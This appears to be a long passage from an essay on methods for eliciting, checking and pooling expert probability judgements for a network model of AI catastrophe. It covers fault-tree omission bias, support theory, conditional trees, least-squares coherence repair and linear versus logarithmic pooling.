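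### Whether the protocols improve accuracy

Hemming and colleagues asked 76 people, in eight groups, to predict 14 quantities for the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the number of stranded turtles. The groups' pooled answers were almost always closer to the real figures than individuals' answers were, and both improved in a second round after discussion. Averaging alone explains part of the groups' advantage, because the squared error of an average is never greater than the average of the squared errors. The improvement after discussion is better evidence for the protocol.

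In Wintle and colleagues' study, five groups of five people used IDEA to judge 25 findings in the social and behavioural sciences whose replication results the researchers already knew. For 84% of the findings, the groups' probability of replication was on the correct side of 50%. Earlier studies of similar questions reached 58% to 86% with simple surveys and 61% to 86% with prediction markets, in which people bet on the outcome. IDEA's result is near the top of these ranges, but the studies used different findings, and some findings are easier to judge than others.

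Like the agreement score for rebuilt tables, this measure says little about rare events, since every entry in the invented table is below 50%.

A mistake that experts share can remain however many of their judgments are pooled. Wintle and colleagues cite a study of preclinical cancer research in which experts predicted replication in 73% of their forecasts, but none of the five experiments replicated.

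Soares and colleagues find "little to no empirical evidence" for choosing one protocol over another. According to *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (2020), sharing information between participants improves Delphi-style forecasts, which favours IDEA over a Delphi study without discussion. But these tests mostly used questions whose answers the researchers could check, and nobody can yet check answers about an AI catastrophe.

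### Preparing and running the interviews

Renooij recommends choosing experts who helped to draw the diagram, because they already know what each event means, and cites research that puts the best group size at about three. IDEA's developers prefer a larger and more varied group. Hemming and colleagues cite research from many fields in which experience, education and reputation did not predict who would judge accurately. A modeller can follow both pieces of advice by having the people who drew the diagram define its events and a wider group give the numbers, though the newcomers must first learn the diagram.

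Training should start with questions about events whose frequencies are known, so that experts can see how far off their estimates were. It should also include some questions from the experts' field, which for AI risk could be about security incidents in the coming months. PBL notes that even technical terms can mislead, since some people give the mean when asked for the median. Renooij warns against discouraging experts with their own errors, and advises telling them that the interviewer wants their honest judgement and that rough first answers are enough.

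Experts should have the written definitions in front of them throughout. Two experts can agree about the world and still give different probabilities for C if one counts a single missed warning as failed oversight and the other requires every safeguard to fail. Hemming and colleagues credit the discussion between rounds with removing this kind of ambiguity.

Experts should see all the rows for one child node together so that they can compare them. The drawback is that an expert's first answer may anchor the later ones. Starting different experts on different rows would at least keep this from biasing the whole group in the same direction. It also helps to ask which row should have the higher probability before asking by how much. *Probability Assessments from Multiple Experts* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2010) compared one Dutch expert's probabilities with those of 38 others and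 found that such qualitative information was more robust than the numbers.

Fatigue limits how many probabilities an expert can estimate. Renooij advises sessions of no more than an hour, half the length of the cancer interviews, with two interviewers present, one of whom can record remarks that don't fit on the answer sheet. Wintle and colleagues allowed about 15 minutes for each private first answer and another 15 for discussion. At that pace, the eight rows of the invented table would take four hours, and a table with five yes-or-no parents would take 16. Van der Gaag and colleagues therefore use the quick scale for a first pass and slower methods only for the probabilities that most affect the network's results.

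## How does the structure shown to experts change their answers?

Experts usually have the diagram in view when they answer, however carefully the interviewer words the questions. People tend to treat the causes they are shown as nearly all the causes there are. The total probability they give an event also changes with how it is divided into parts.

### A car that fails to start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied this with a fault tree, a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes. Theirs covered the reasons a car might not start. It had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine faults, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh called "all other problems". They asked college students to imagine 100 occasions on which a car failed to start and to estimate how many belonged to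 each branch.

Some students saw a tree with three of the named branches removed. The researchers told everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility. A student who noticed the gap should have put the missing failures under "all other problems".

The table gives the average answers in percent, as printed in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), along with those of professional mechanics who did the same task. A dash marks a branch the group did not see.

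| Branch | Students, full tree (93) | Students, first short tree (29) | Students, second short tree (26) | Mechanics, full tree (13) | Mechanics, first short tree (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – | 41.0 | 48.3 |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 | 10.8 | – |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – | 9.6 | 22.9 |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 | 24.8 | – |
| Other engine faults | 7.6 | 11.6 | – | 5.1 | 7.3 |
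| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 | 2.5 | – |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 | 6.0 | 21.5 |
| What "all other" should have been | | 46.8 | 61.1 | | 44.1 |

Students with the full tree put 39 of the 100 failures in the starting, ignition and mischief branches. When those branches were removed, the "all other problems" branch should have risen by 39, from 7.8 to 46.8. It rose by only 6.2, about a sixth of the expected increase. Students who saw the shortened tree spread the rest over the other remaining branches.

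The mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, moved about 41% of the missing failures into "all other problems", against 16% for the students, although the groups were too small for a precise comparison. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, which is a little harsh, but the mechanics still gave "all other problems" less than half the share it should have had.

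The experiment compared the groups' answers with one another, not with repair records, so it doesn't show which group was right. But a second study found that people who saw a short tree also gave a lower probability that a car would fail to start. Leaving out branches therefore lowered the total probability as well as distorting the shares assigned to each cause, and catastrophe models are usually built to estimate the total.

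Suppose a modeller leaves U, access by a malicious group, out of the invented example. The probability of C is 4.05%, but it would be 2.75% if U could never happen, so 1.30 percentage points depend on U. Experts who thought carefully about everything missing from the diagram would include those points in their other answers. If they made up only 41% of the gap, as the mechanics did, the total would be about 3.3%, and at the students' rate it would be about 3.0%. These figures only illustrate the direction of the error, because the mechanics and students were judging car trouble, not catastrophes. The leak in a noisy-OR gate plays the same role as "all other problems", and experts are likely to set it too low for the same reason.

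### What diagrams tend to leave out

Slovic and colleagues also list ways experts have overlooked routes to disaster. One is failing to anticipate that a single event can disable several safeguards at once. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because the builders had not separated the safety systems' electrical cables. Another is failing to see how a system works as a whole. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls.

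People also respond to safety measures. Dams and levees make floods rarer, but they encourage building on the flood plain, and the average yearly loss was larger after the dams than before. Similarly, an AI developer who trusts a new monitoring system might release a more dangerous model sooner. Before the experts give any numbers, an interviewer can go through a list of such effects with them and ask whether the diagram has an event for each one.

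### Why people miss the missing branches

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations. The first was availability, meaning that causes not on the page don't come to mind. The second was ambiguity, since someone might file a cause from a missing branch under one that remains (a corroded battery cable could count as a battery fault or a starting fault). The third was credibility. People may reasonably assume that whoever drew the tree listed the important causes, in which case giving the "all other" branch a low probability is not a mistake.

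The researchers varied the credibility of the story that came with the tree, and separately observed how people thought of causes and sorted them into categories. Availability was a broad threat to such estimates, and ambiguity that the tree's designers could not remove made the problem worse. The story's credibility explained none of the effect.

The students' instructions warned that the diagram was incomplete, but this didn't help much, which suggests that credibility wasn't the cause. It makes more sense for each expert to write down their own routes to a catastrophe before seeing the modeller's. Definitions help with ambiguity. For example, if an employee switches off the monitoring and sells a system to a criminal group, two experts could reasonably classify the case under different parent nodes.

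### Support theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler developed support theory to explain why an event's judged probability depends on its description. In their theory, people don't attach probabilities to events directly. They attach them to descriptions, and each description has a degree of support, which is the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is then

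support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B).

Spelling out the parts of an event, which the theory calls unpacking, usually raises the event's support because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes them more vivid. The support for "an AI catastrophe" is therefore no greater than the support for "an AI catastrophe, whether through misaligned goals, a malicious group or some other route". The support for this longer description is no greater than the sum of the supports for the routes when people consider them one at a time.

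Suppose "an AI catastrophe" has support 5 and "no AI catastrophe" has 95, so the judged probability is 5%. If naming the routes raises the 5 to 8 without telling the expert anything new, the probability becomes 8 ÷ 103, or 7.8%. If an interviewer instead unpacks the other side by asking about "no AI catastrophe, whether because systems stay limited, because their goals are sound or because oversight catches the problems", and this raises the 95 to 120, the probability of a catastrophe falls to 5 ÷ 125, or 4%, again without the expert learning anything new.

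The car experiment fits the theory because "all other problems" names no particular fault and so brings little evidence to mind. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch more important when the tree showed it as two branches.

Support theory doesn't predict which description leads to the more accurate answer. Unpacking corrects the estimate of an expert who had forgotten a serious route, but it can also inflate the estimate of one who had already considered every route and now dwells on the most vivid one. Without records to distinguish these cases, a careful interviewer unpacks both outcomes in equal detail.

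### Drift towards equal shares

Dividing an event into different parts can change experts' answers even when the parts don't remind them of any new evidence. Fox and Clemen, in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people's probabilities lean towards an equal split among the options listed, which they call partition dependence. They propose that people start by giving every option the same probability, the "ignorance prior", and then adjust too little for what they know. The cancer specialists who spaced their marks evenly along a line may have been doing something similar.

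The wording of a question can have this effect even when the question lists no options. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of experiments that Fox and Rottenstreich published in 2003, discusses a question about whether Sunday will be the hottest day of the week. One wording suggests two possibilities, that Sunday will be hotter than the other days or that it won't, which suggests a starting probability of one half. Another leads people to compare Sunday with each of the other six days, so they start from one seventh.

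*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, a paper on reducing this bias, uses a model that combines the support for an event with an equal-shares term. In a simple version,

answer = w × (1 ÷ number of options) + (1 − w) × what the expert would say without the bias,

where w is the weight of the equal split. Suppose w is 0.05 and the interviewer asks yes-or-no questions about every row of the invented table. In the row for G alone, the answer would be 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.002, or 2.7%, which is 13 times too high. The total would be 6.3% instead of 4.05%.

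The choice of states for the child also changes the total. If C had four levels and only the top one counted as a catastrophe, the bias would add 0.05 ÷ 4 and the total would be 5.1%. If three of the four levels were different sizes of catastrophe, the total would be 7.6%. Modellers often choose these levels for convenience, without expecting them to affect the total.

The simple model can't be quite right for rare events. An expert who answers 0.002 to a yes-or-no question must have a w of at most 0.004, because the model never gives an answer below w/2. People who are used to small probabilities probably have a weaker bias, or one that takes a different form.

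The model suggests that differences between rows are safer to use than ratios. The equal-shares term is the same in every row, so subtracting one row from another cancels it. With w at 0.05, the difference between the row for M and G and the row for G alone shrinks only from 0.298 to 0.283, while their ratio falls from 150 to about 12. Biased answers are therefore more reliable for estimating how many percentage points of risk better oversight would remove than for estimating how many times safer it would make us.

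The most direct way to test whether structure affects experts' answers is to show each half of a panel a different diagram of how the same event breaks down. If the halves disagree by more than chance would explain, the gap shows how much the diagram affects the answers.

### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The answer format can matter even more than the division. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public about the risk that AI causes human extinction, the median answer was 5% with one version of the question and 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, with another. The versions differed both in the example probabilities shown and in whether people answered in percentages or odds, so it isn't clear how much each difference contributed.

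This complicates Renooij's advice to use odds for rare events, because the examples that usually accompany odds may suggest how small the probability should be. Someone who has never thought about the question has little else to base an answer on.

Specialists may be less easily swayed. One of the institute's staff has argued that most experts in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament already had settled views, and that the superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, were comfortable with small probabilities. But the tournament's materials listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of them exactly 5%, and the AI experts finished with a median of 3%. The superforecasters had the same list and finished at 0.38%. The experts may have anchored on the list, or they may belong to the community that produced the earlier estimates and share its opinion.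 Asking some experts in percentages and others in odds, without examples, would help distinguish these explanations.

### More routes and more steps

A modeller can divide a catastrophe into alternative routes, any one of which is enough to cause it, or into steps that must all happen. These two approaches tend to push the total probability in opposite directions.

Adding routes to the model raises the total probability of catastrophe. If an expert is reluctant to give any named route less than 0.5%, twelve independent routes in a noisy-OR gate produce a total of at least 1 − 0.995¹², or 5.8%, even if the expert considers most of them close to impossible. The increase is justified to the extent that the expert had overlooked real dangers, but it counts them twice if the leak, the probability assigned to unlisted routes, already covered them and nobody lowered it.

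Adding necessary steps to an argument can lower the probability calculated for its conclusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone who doubts a claim breaks it into many stages, gives each a probability that looks generous, and multiplies them into a tiny number. The drift towards equal shares is one way this can happen. If six steps each have a probability of 90%, the conclusion has a probability of 53%. An expert with a strong pull towards 50% (w = 0.3) would say 78% for each step, which multiplies to 23%.

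Experts can also forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened. In the version of the invented example with a race between developers, M has probability 0.2 overall but about 0.31 once oversight has failed, so the probability of G and M together is 0.125. An expert who gave 0.2 for M after oversight had failed would get 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, about a third too low. The error can grow with each further step that shares the same cause.

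Defenders of long chains can reply that a conclusion which needs six things to be true is less likely than any one of them. People who answer in a single step may overlook this, since a detailed story can seem more plausible than a vague one. The drift towards 50% can also make the total too high. If each of the six steps had a true probability of 20%, the same expert would say 29%, and the product would be about nine times too high. The method therefore biases the total downwards only when most of the steps are likelier than not. One forecaster in the tournament suspected that this drift affects chains like Carlsmith's, because people cannot properly imagine each step and fall back on something near 50%.

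An interviewer can check whether splitting an outcome into many steps has lowered its estimated probability by doing the same for the opposite outcome. Avoiding a catastrophe might require developers to notice a fault, report it, agree on a remedy and apply it in time. If the experts' answers imply that both the catastrophe and its avoidance are unlikely, the low totals come from multiplying the steps, not from the experts' beliefs about AI.

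### Splitting the question or asking it directly

Given these biases, a modeller might do better to ask experts directly how likely the outcome is than to split it into steps, because splitting multiplies the errors made at each step. Suppose experts are typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 on each of six steps. If these errors are independent, some of them cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.7. Splitting is then more accurate only if a direct answer would typically be wrong by more than that. If all six errors are in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 1.5⁶, or more than 11. Independence is hard to count on when the same experts answer every question while looking at the same diagram.

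Researchers at SaferAI, the organisation behind Murray and colleagues' method for modelling AI-enabled cyberattacks, have defended splitting the question into steps against a critic who would rather ask security experts directly for the expected damage. The critic argues that experts who answer the broad question can allow for anything they consider important. For example, if attacks become very profitable, many more people may attempt them, and defenders who lose money will spend more on protection. A model built from narrow steps omits such effects unless someone adds them.

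SaferAI's researchers reply that experts in their workshops found narrow questions easier to reason about, and that groups agreed on them more readily. They also suspect that experts answering the broad question have different scenarios in mind without realising it. They concede that errors in combining the narrow answers might cancel out the gain, and that the studies usually cited in favour of splitting questions, from 1988 to 1996, may not apply to models like theirs.

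The critic seems right that easy agreement on narrow questions is a poor reason to split a risk estimate into parts. If experts accept every narrow number and still disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, and the modeller's diagram hides that disagreement. The better argument for splitting is that a single number can't show where the risk comes from. SaferAI's researchers want to know which step of an attack a capable AI system makes easier, so that defenders can decide what to strengthen. A somewhat less accurate total may be acceptable for that purpose, but it may not be for deciding whether a risk exceeds a limit.

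Modellers can collect both kinds of answer with little extra effort by asking for the total probability before showing experts the diagram. An expert who has just spent an hour on M, U and G will answer that question with those three causes in mind.

### Conditional trees

Experts are less likely to adopt a modeller's blind spots if they propose the events themselves. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a way of doing this that the Forecasting Research Institute tested between May 2022 and October 2023. A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network in which each event makes the final outcome more or less likely by some factor. In the paper's example, learning that someone has had a vaccine halves their probability of infection, and then learning that they were exposed to the disease multiplies it by 3.5.

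They interviewed 24 people one at a time, 21 of them experts on AI or existential risk and three of them superforecasters. An interview took about an hour:

1. The interviewer explained the method, which took ten minutes or less.
2. The interviewee estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, which McCaslin and colleagues defined as a population below 5,000.
3. The interviewee suggested events that would considerably change that estimate. Each had to be at least 10% likely, either outright or once an earlier event in the tree had happened.
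4. For each chosen event, the interviewee gave a new probability of extinction, supposing that it had occurred.

Most interviews followed one path of increasingly serious warning signs at three dates. The team first used 2030, 2050 and 2070 but found that these dates worked poorly for people who expect rapid progress, so it let interviewees choose their own. Interviewers asked for the total probability of catastrophe before asking about the events, which kept the tree of events from influencing that estimate.

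A modeller can turn these answers into a small table. If an expert gives C a total probability of 4.05%, failed oversight a probability of 40%, and C a probability of 9.0% when oversight fails, then the probability of C when oversight holds must be (0.0405 − 0.4 × 0.090) ÷ 0.6, or about 0.8%. The answers average over everything else, so they can't fill the separate rows of a table with several parents. The events also don't have to be causes. A warning sign may only reveal a danger that was already there, and drawing it as a parent would wrongly suggest that removing the sign reduces the risk.

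Question writers then turned the interviewees' suggestions into 75 precisely defined forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds about extinction. McCaslin and colleagues scored the questions by value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to change their mind, so an unlikely event scores low even if it would be alarming. They compared 13 of their questions with the ten AI questions that had drawn the most forecasters on two public platforms.

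Nine of the 13 questions from the interviews scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among questions that will have an answer by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For 2050 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The best question, about an AI system causing large-scale deaths and meeting an ineffective response, would resolve an expected 6.3% of the forecasters' uncertainty about extinction, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

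The interview questions also covered a different mix of topics from a larger set of questions on the platforms. Concrete harms from AI made up 20% of the topics in the interview questions and 7% in the platform set. Alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the intended goals, made up 20% and 12%. A modeller who took events from the popular questions would have had a noticeably different diagram.

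The scores measure how much eight people expected to change their minds, not whether the events predict extinction, and some of the forecasts were made in a minute or less. The tree also depends on who proposes the events, and 13 of the 21 experts put the risk of extinction above 10%. Superforecasters tended to find concrete harms informative, while the experts also valued questions about alignment. The method can reduce the availability problem that Russo and Kolzow found, because one interviewee may think of a danger that another forgot, but it still misses dangers that occur to none of them.

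The process is laborious, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest turning only one or two events from each interview into full questions.

### Sorting cards before drawing arrows

Experts may also disagree about what the events mean. To find out, the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project, which set out to map the disagreements behind different estimates of AI risk, tried pile sorting, a technique from sociology and anthropology. The expert groups cards with AI safety terms in whatever way seems useful, while explaining the choices aloud. Experts can add cards for anything missing and copy a card that belongs in more than one group. The interviewer asks why certain cards belong together and whether other experts would agree.

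The team wanted to do this before asking for any numbers, because experts may mean different things by a term like human-level AI, or doubt that the idea makes sense. Experts who sort the cards differently may also need different diagrams. If an expert puts misaligned goals and malicious access in one pile called "loss of control", a table that treats them as separate parent variables will confuse that expert.

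When the team described the method, they had tried it only among themselves and had found no way to summarise the results except by discussing each session at length. Pile sorting produces no probabilities. The interviewer also still chooses the first set of cards, so an expert may accept that set as complete, much as the students accepted the short tree. Handing out blank cards first would be a simple way to test this.

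## What can be done when the answers contradict one another?

An interviewer who asks for the total probability before showing the diagram gets two figures, the expert's direct answer and the total calculated from the finished table, and these can differ widely. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, describe earlier experiments in which students judged how likely terrorism was. On average, their probabilities for attacks by Al Qaeda and by anyone else added up to 2.4 times their probability for terrorism as a whole.

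Answers that break the rules of probability are incoherent. A table for a yes-or-no child variable can't be incoherent by itself, because each row can hold any number between 0 and 1. Incoherence can appear only when the expert answers more questions than the table needs.

Suppose the expert who filled in the invented table also directly estimates a 10% probability of a catastrophe and a 40% probability that, given a catastrophe, a system had misaligned goals. The table implies 4.05% and 71%, so at least some of the expert's answers have to change.

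### Returning the conflict to the expert

The interviewer can begin by finding where the answers differ. The direct answers imply a 4% chance of a catastrophe with misaligned goals and a 6% chance of one without them, while the table gives 2.9% and 1.2%. About four fifths of the gap therefore comes from catastrophes without misaligned goals, so the interviewer should ask about those.

The expert may have a danger in mind that the diagram lacks. Adding one more independent cause that leads to a catastrophe with probability 6% would raise the total to 9.8% and lower the probability of misaligned goals after a catastrophe to 40%, almost exactly what the expert said. One missing event would then explain the contradiction, and the experiment with the car that fails to start suggests that missing events are common. But the expert may instead find 6% for an unnamed danger absurd and decide that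 the 10% was a loose guess. The interviewer should not hint at which number is wrong, since both the direct answer and the rows may be biased.

Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, accept that people can often resolve contradictions in their answers themselves, but still want a formal method. They cite the statistician Leonard Savage, who complained that people give up opinions they are unsure of to keep the ones they are sure of, but the theory of probability doesn't account for that difference. An interviewer can account for it by asking how far each answer might move on further thought. When a subject estimated the probabilities of various causes of his own death, Lindley and his colleagues asked him for a range around each answer and let the answers with wide ranges change most.

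Ranges can also resolve a conflict. If the expert accepts any total from 3% to 15%, the table's 4.05% already fits.

### Changing all the answers as little as possible

Lindley and his co-authors compare the analyst to a surveyor whose measured angles and distances don't quite fit together. The surveyor looks for positions that obey the laws of geometry and stay close to the measurements. The analyst can likewise assume that the expert has coherent probabilities, which the interview distorts a little, and use least squares to find the coherent set with the smallest sum of squared differences from the expert's answers.

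Suppose the expert has given a direct answer for the effect and one answer for each row. Write K for the probability of each row's combination of causes, and take these as known. The repair is then

new total = direct answer + (total from the rows − direct answer) ÷ (1 + K₁² + K₂² + …)

new row = old row + K × (direct answer − new total)

In the 1978 report's example, someone puts the probability of a major energy crisis in the next decade at 0.7. They also put it at 0.5 if new methods of using solar energy arrive and 0.8 if they don't, and they think the new methods have an even chance of arriving. The two rows give a total of 0.65. The squares of the two Ks add up to 0.5, so the new total is 0.7 + (0.65 − 0.7) ÷ 1.5, or 0.67.

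For the invented table, the squares of the eight Ks add up to 0.205. The new total is 0.10 + (0.0405 − 0.10) ÷ 1.205, or 5.1%. This total stays close to the table's figure because the formula treats the errors in the rows as independent, so they partly cancel. If the expert left out a cause, all the rows are too low and their errors don't cancel.

Lindley and colleagues examined correlated errors in the energy example. With a correlation of 0.5 between the answers, the repaired value stayed at 0.67, but precision rose by only 50% instead of tripling.

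The simple formula also handles rare events oddly. It changes each row in proportion to how common its combination of causes is, so the row in which nothing has gone wrong changes most, rising from 0.1% to 1.8%. Lindley and colleagues think it more reasonable to measure errors in log-odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), because people's answers vary less in absolute terms near 0 or 1 than near one half. Repeating the repair on that scale gives a more sensible table.

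| | Expert's answer | Repaired in probabilities | Repaired in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total probability of C | 0.100 | 0.051 | 0.046 |
| Row with no causes | 0.001 | 0.018 | 0.001 |
| Row with M and G | 0.300 | 0.303 | 0.353 |

These repairs use only one of the direct answers. To use both, the analyst can separately repair the answers about catastrophes with and without misaligned goals. On the probability scale, this gives a 4.8% total probability of catastrophe and a 59% probability of misaligned goals given a catastrophe. All these totals are about half of the 9.8% that a missing cause would explain. Least squares finds a compromise between the answers regardless of why they differ, so an analyst should use it only for conflict that remains after talking to the expert.

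### When repair is certain to help

For some questions, the repaired answers are always more accurate than the originals. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, by Karvetski and colleagues, students judged statements on 60 topics. The statements on one topic were that the first man on the moon was Neil Armstrong, that it was Buzz Aldrin, that it was not Armstrong, and that it was either Armstrong or Aldrin.

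In an invented example, a student gives a probability of 0.7 that Armstrong was the first person on the Moon, 0.2 that Aldrin was, and 0.8 that it was one of the two. The first two answers add up to 0.9, which is 0.1 more than the third. Least squares spreads the correction evenly across the three answers, giving 0.667, 0.167 and 0.833. Armstrong was first, so the correct answers are 1, 0 and 1, and the sum of the squared errors falls from 0.170 to 0.167. It would also have fallen if Aldrin had been first, or if neither had.

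The improvement is guaranteed but tiny, because the student's answers were only slightly incoherent. In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues limit the guarantee to answers related by addition and subtraction. Conditional probabilities combine by multiplication, so an analyst who repairs a whole network cannot rely on the guarantee.

### Giving more weight to coherent experts

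The distance a repair has to move someone's answers may also indicate how much that person knows, and researchers have used it to weight the members of a group. The student's score above is the square root of the summed squared changes, about 0.058, and a perfectly coherent student would score zero. One rule ranks people from most to least coherent and gives them weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Other rules have a setting that controls how much incoherence lowers a person's weight. At one extreme everyone counts equally, and at the other only the most coherent person counts.

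*Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, by Predd and colleagues in 2008, repaired contradictory answers by adjusting them to be consistent. According to Collins and his co-authors, this method made group forecasts of sports and economic events more accurate. In two experiments with 58 students, Karvetski and colleagues repaired the answers and then weighted people by coherence, which improved accuracy by up to 30% over a plain average. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* used nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 American election, from about 16,000 people, and weighting people by credibility gave better forecasts than repair alone.

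Mandel and colleagues asked 50 British intelligence analysts to judge which of four tribes a detained man belonged to, based on the tribes' sizes and 12 clues of known reliability. Repairing and then combining the analysts' answers cut the average error by 61%. That figure is for both steps together, so it doesn't show what coherence weights add. Half the analysts had just learned a standard intelligence technique for comparing hypotheses, and they did slightly worse than the others.

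Collins and his co-authors reanalysed the moon-landing data and four experiments on reasoning from statistics, and proposed two reasons why the weights work. In tasks like the one with the tribes, the correct answer follows from the rules of probability, so anyone who breaks the rules must get it wrong. On general-knowledge questions, people who know the answer tend to be consistent about it, so coherence is only a clue that someone knows. Questions about AI catastrophe are closer to general-knowledge questions, but nobody knows the answers to them.

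They also found that the weights work less well when the question format makes it easy to be coherent. This conflicts with the advice to let experts see all the rows together, because that helps everyone to be coherent, and coherence then no longer distinguishes the well informed from the rest. A modeller who wants to use coherence weights would have to space out the overlapping questions, as one of Karvetski's two experiments did.

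### What coherence does not show

A coherent expert can be badly wrong. Someone who gives 0.5 for every row of the invented table and 50% for the total is coherent, and so is someone who gives zero throughout. An expert who has argued about AI risk for years may give consistent answers from practice, whether or not their views are right.

Some early studies found no consistent link between coherence and accuracy. Collins and his co-authors reply that these studies were too small to detect one, and that later studies found one. But in their own results, coherence on one task predicted little about accuracy on another. The heaviest coherence weights sometimes made the group less accurate.

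The usual incoherence score also works badly for rare events, because it measures plain differences in probability and so favours people who give small numbers. Suppose one expert says 0.1% for the total while the rows imply 0.01%, and another says 30% while the rows imply 20%. The first expert is inconsistent by a factor of ten and the second by a factor of only 1.5. But the second expert would get less weight, because their gap in percentage points is over a hundred times larger. On a panel about AI catastrophe, this score would push the group's estimate down for reasons unrelated to what the experts know. Measuring the gaps in log-odds avoids this.

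### Two ways to average experts

Once each expert's answers are coherent, the analyst still has to combine the experts, which the literature calls pooling. Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the probabilities:

pooled probability = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + … , with weights that add up to one.

For each state of the event, logarithmic (or geometric) pooling raises each probability to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. It then rescales these products so that they add up to one. For a yes-or-no event, this is the same as taking the weighted average of the log-odds.

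Suppose three equally weighted experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 3% and 40%. Linear pooling gives 14.4% and logarithmic pooling 2.7%. Under linear pooling, the 40% answer keeps the result above 13%, whatever the other two experts say. Under logarithmic pooling, a single answer of exactly zero makes the result zero. Published guesses about the probability of human extinction from AI differ so widely that the choice of pooling rule can affect the result more than any one expert's answer.

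Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, shows that the rule chosen for combining experts' answers should also determine how to repair them. In his example, two influenza experts judge whether the next pandemic will come in 2019. Amira says 0.5 for yes and 0.1 for no, and Benito says 0.2 and 0.6, so neither expert's answers add up to one. Least squares adds the same amount to both of a person's answers, which changes Amira's to 0.7 and 0.3 and Benito's to 0.3 and 0.7. Multiplying both answers by the same factor instead gives Amira 0.83 and Benito 0.25 for yes.

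With a weight of 0.4 for Amira, linear pooling with the least-squares repair gives 0.46 for yes, whether the analyst repairs or pools first. Logarithmic pooling with the proportional repair gives 0.50 in either order. Pettigrew proves that each pairing gives the same result in either order for any set of states of which exactly one must be true. If the analyst mixes the pairings, the result depends on the order. For example, linear pooling with the proportional repair gives 0.48 if the analyst repairs first and 0.44 if the analyst pools first.

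His results don't show which pair to choose. *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges* (Ariely, Au and colleagues, 2000) reports an advantage of averages over individuals similar to that in the Great Barrier Reef study, but this doesn't show which rule to use for very small probabilities. Linear pooling is the more cautious choice for a catastrophe because one worried expert can raise the result substantially, but one careless high answer can also dominate it.

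Neither rule can give an answer outside the experts' own range. Lindley and colleagues describe a weather forecaster who always says 60% before a rainy day and 40% before a dry one. Someone who knows this record can be certain of rain on hearing "60%". An analyst with good evidence of how an expert's past numbers matched outcomes can therefore do better than averaging.

### Weights from test questions

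Roger Cooke, a specialist in risk analysis, developed the best-known way of using such evidence. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019), a review of pooling methods, defines it as linear pooling with weights that depend on how experts answer calibration questions, whose answers are known.

For each test question, the expert usually gives a middle value and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Over 20 questions, about two true values should fall outside the expert's ranges. An expert whose ranges miss ten gets a weight of almost zero. Among experts who pass this test, those with narrower ranges get more weight, since a very wide range is likely to contain the true value but tells the analyst little.

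To test the method, analysts set the weights using some of the questions and score the group's combined forecast on the rest. Supporters note that performance weights have usually beaten equal weights in such tests, while critics have found the advantage small and unreliable. In a collection of 6,761 expert forecasts with known answers, calibration was only weakly related to how close the forecasts were to the true values. Weights based on a different scoring rule did about as well as Cooke's.

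Experts on AI catastrophe can only be tested with questions about things that happen soon, and someone who judges those well may not judge a catastrophe well. Such tests also can't check small probabilities well, because they barely separate experts whose estimates differ by a factor of ten. Suppose an expert gives 1% to each of 100 independent events and none of them happens. This result has a probability of 37% if the 1% was right, and 90% if the right figure was 0.1%.

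The review also describes the principle of weighting experts equally when nothing is known about their performance, which is probably the right starting point here. Test questions could still identify experts whose ranges are far too narrow.

### Why averaging row by row can mislead

Averaging several experts' answers in each row, the obvious way to get one table, can produce an overall probability that none of them would accept.

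Suppose an effect has one cause and can't occur without it. Expert 1 gives a probability of 0.9 for the cause and 0.01 for the effect given the cause. Expert 2 gives 0.1 and 0.9. (These numbers are invented too.) The averages are 0.5 and 0.455, and multiplying them gives the effect a probability of 22.8%, although neither expert's answers imply more than 9%.

| Method | Probability of the effect |
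|---|---|
| Expert 1 alone | 0.9% |
| Expert 2 alone | 9% |
| Average each answer, then multiply | 22.8% |
| Logarithmic pooling of each answer, then multiply | 11.6% |
| Average the two experts' results | 4.95% |
| Logarithmic pooling of the two results | 2.9% |

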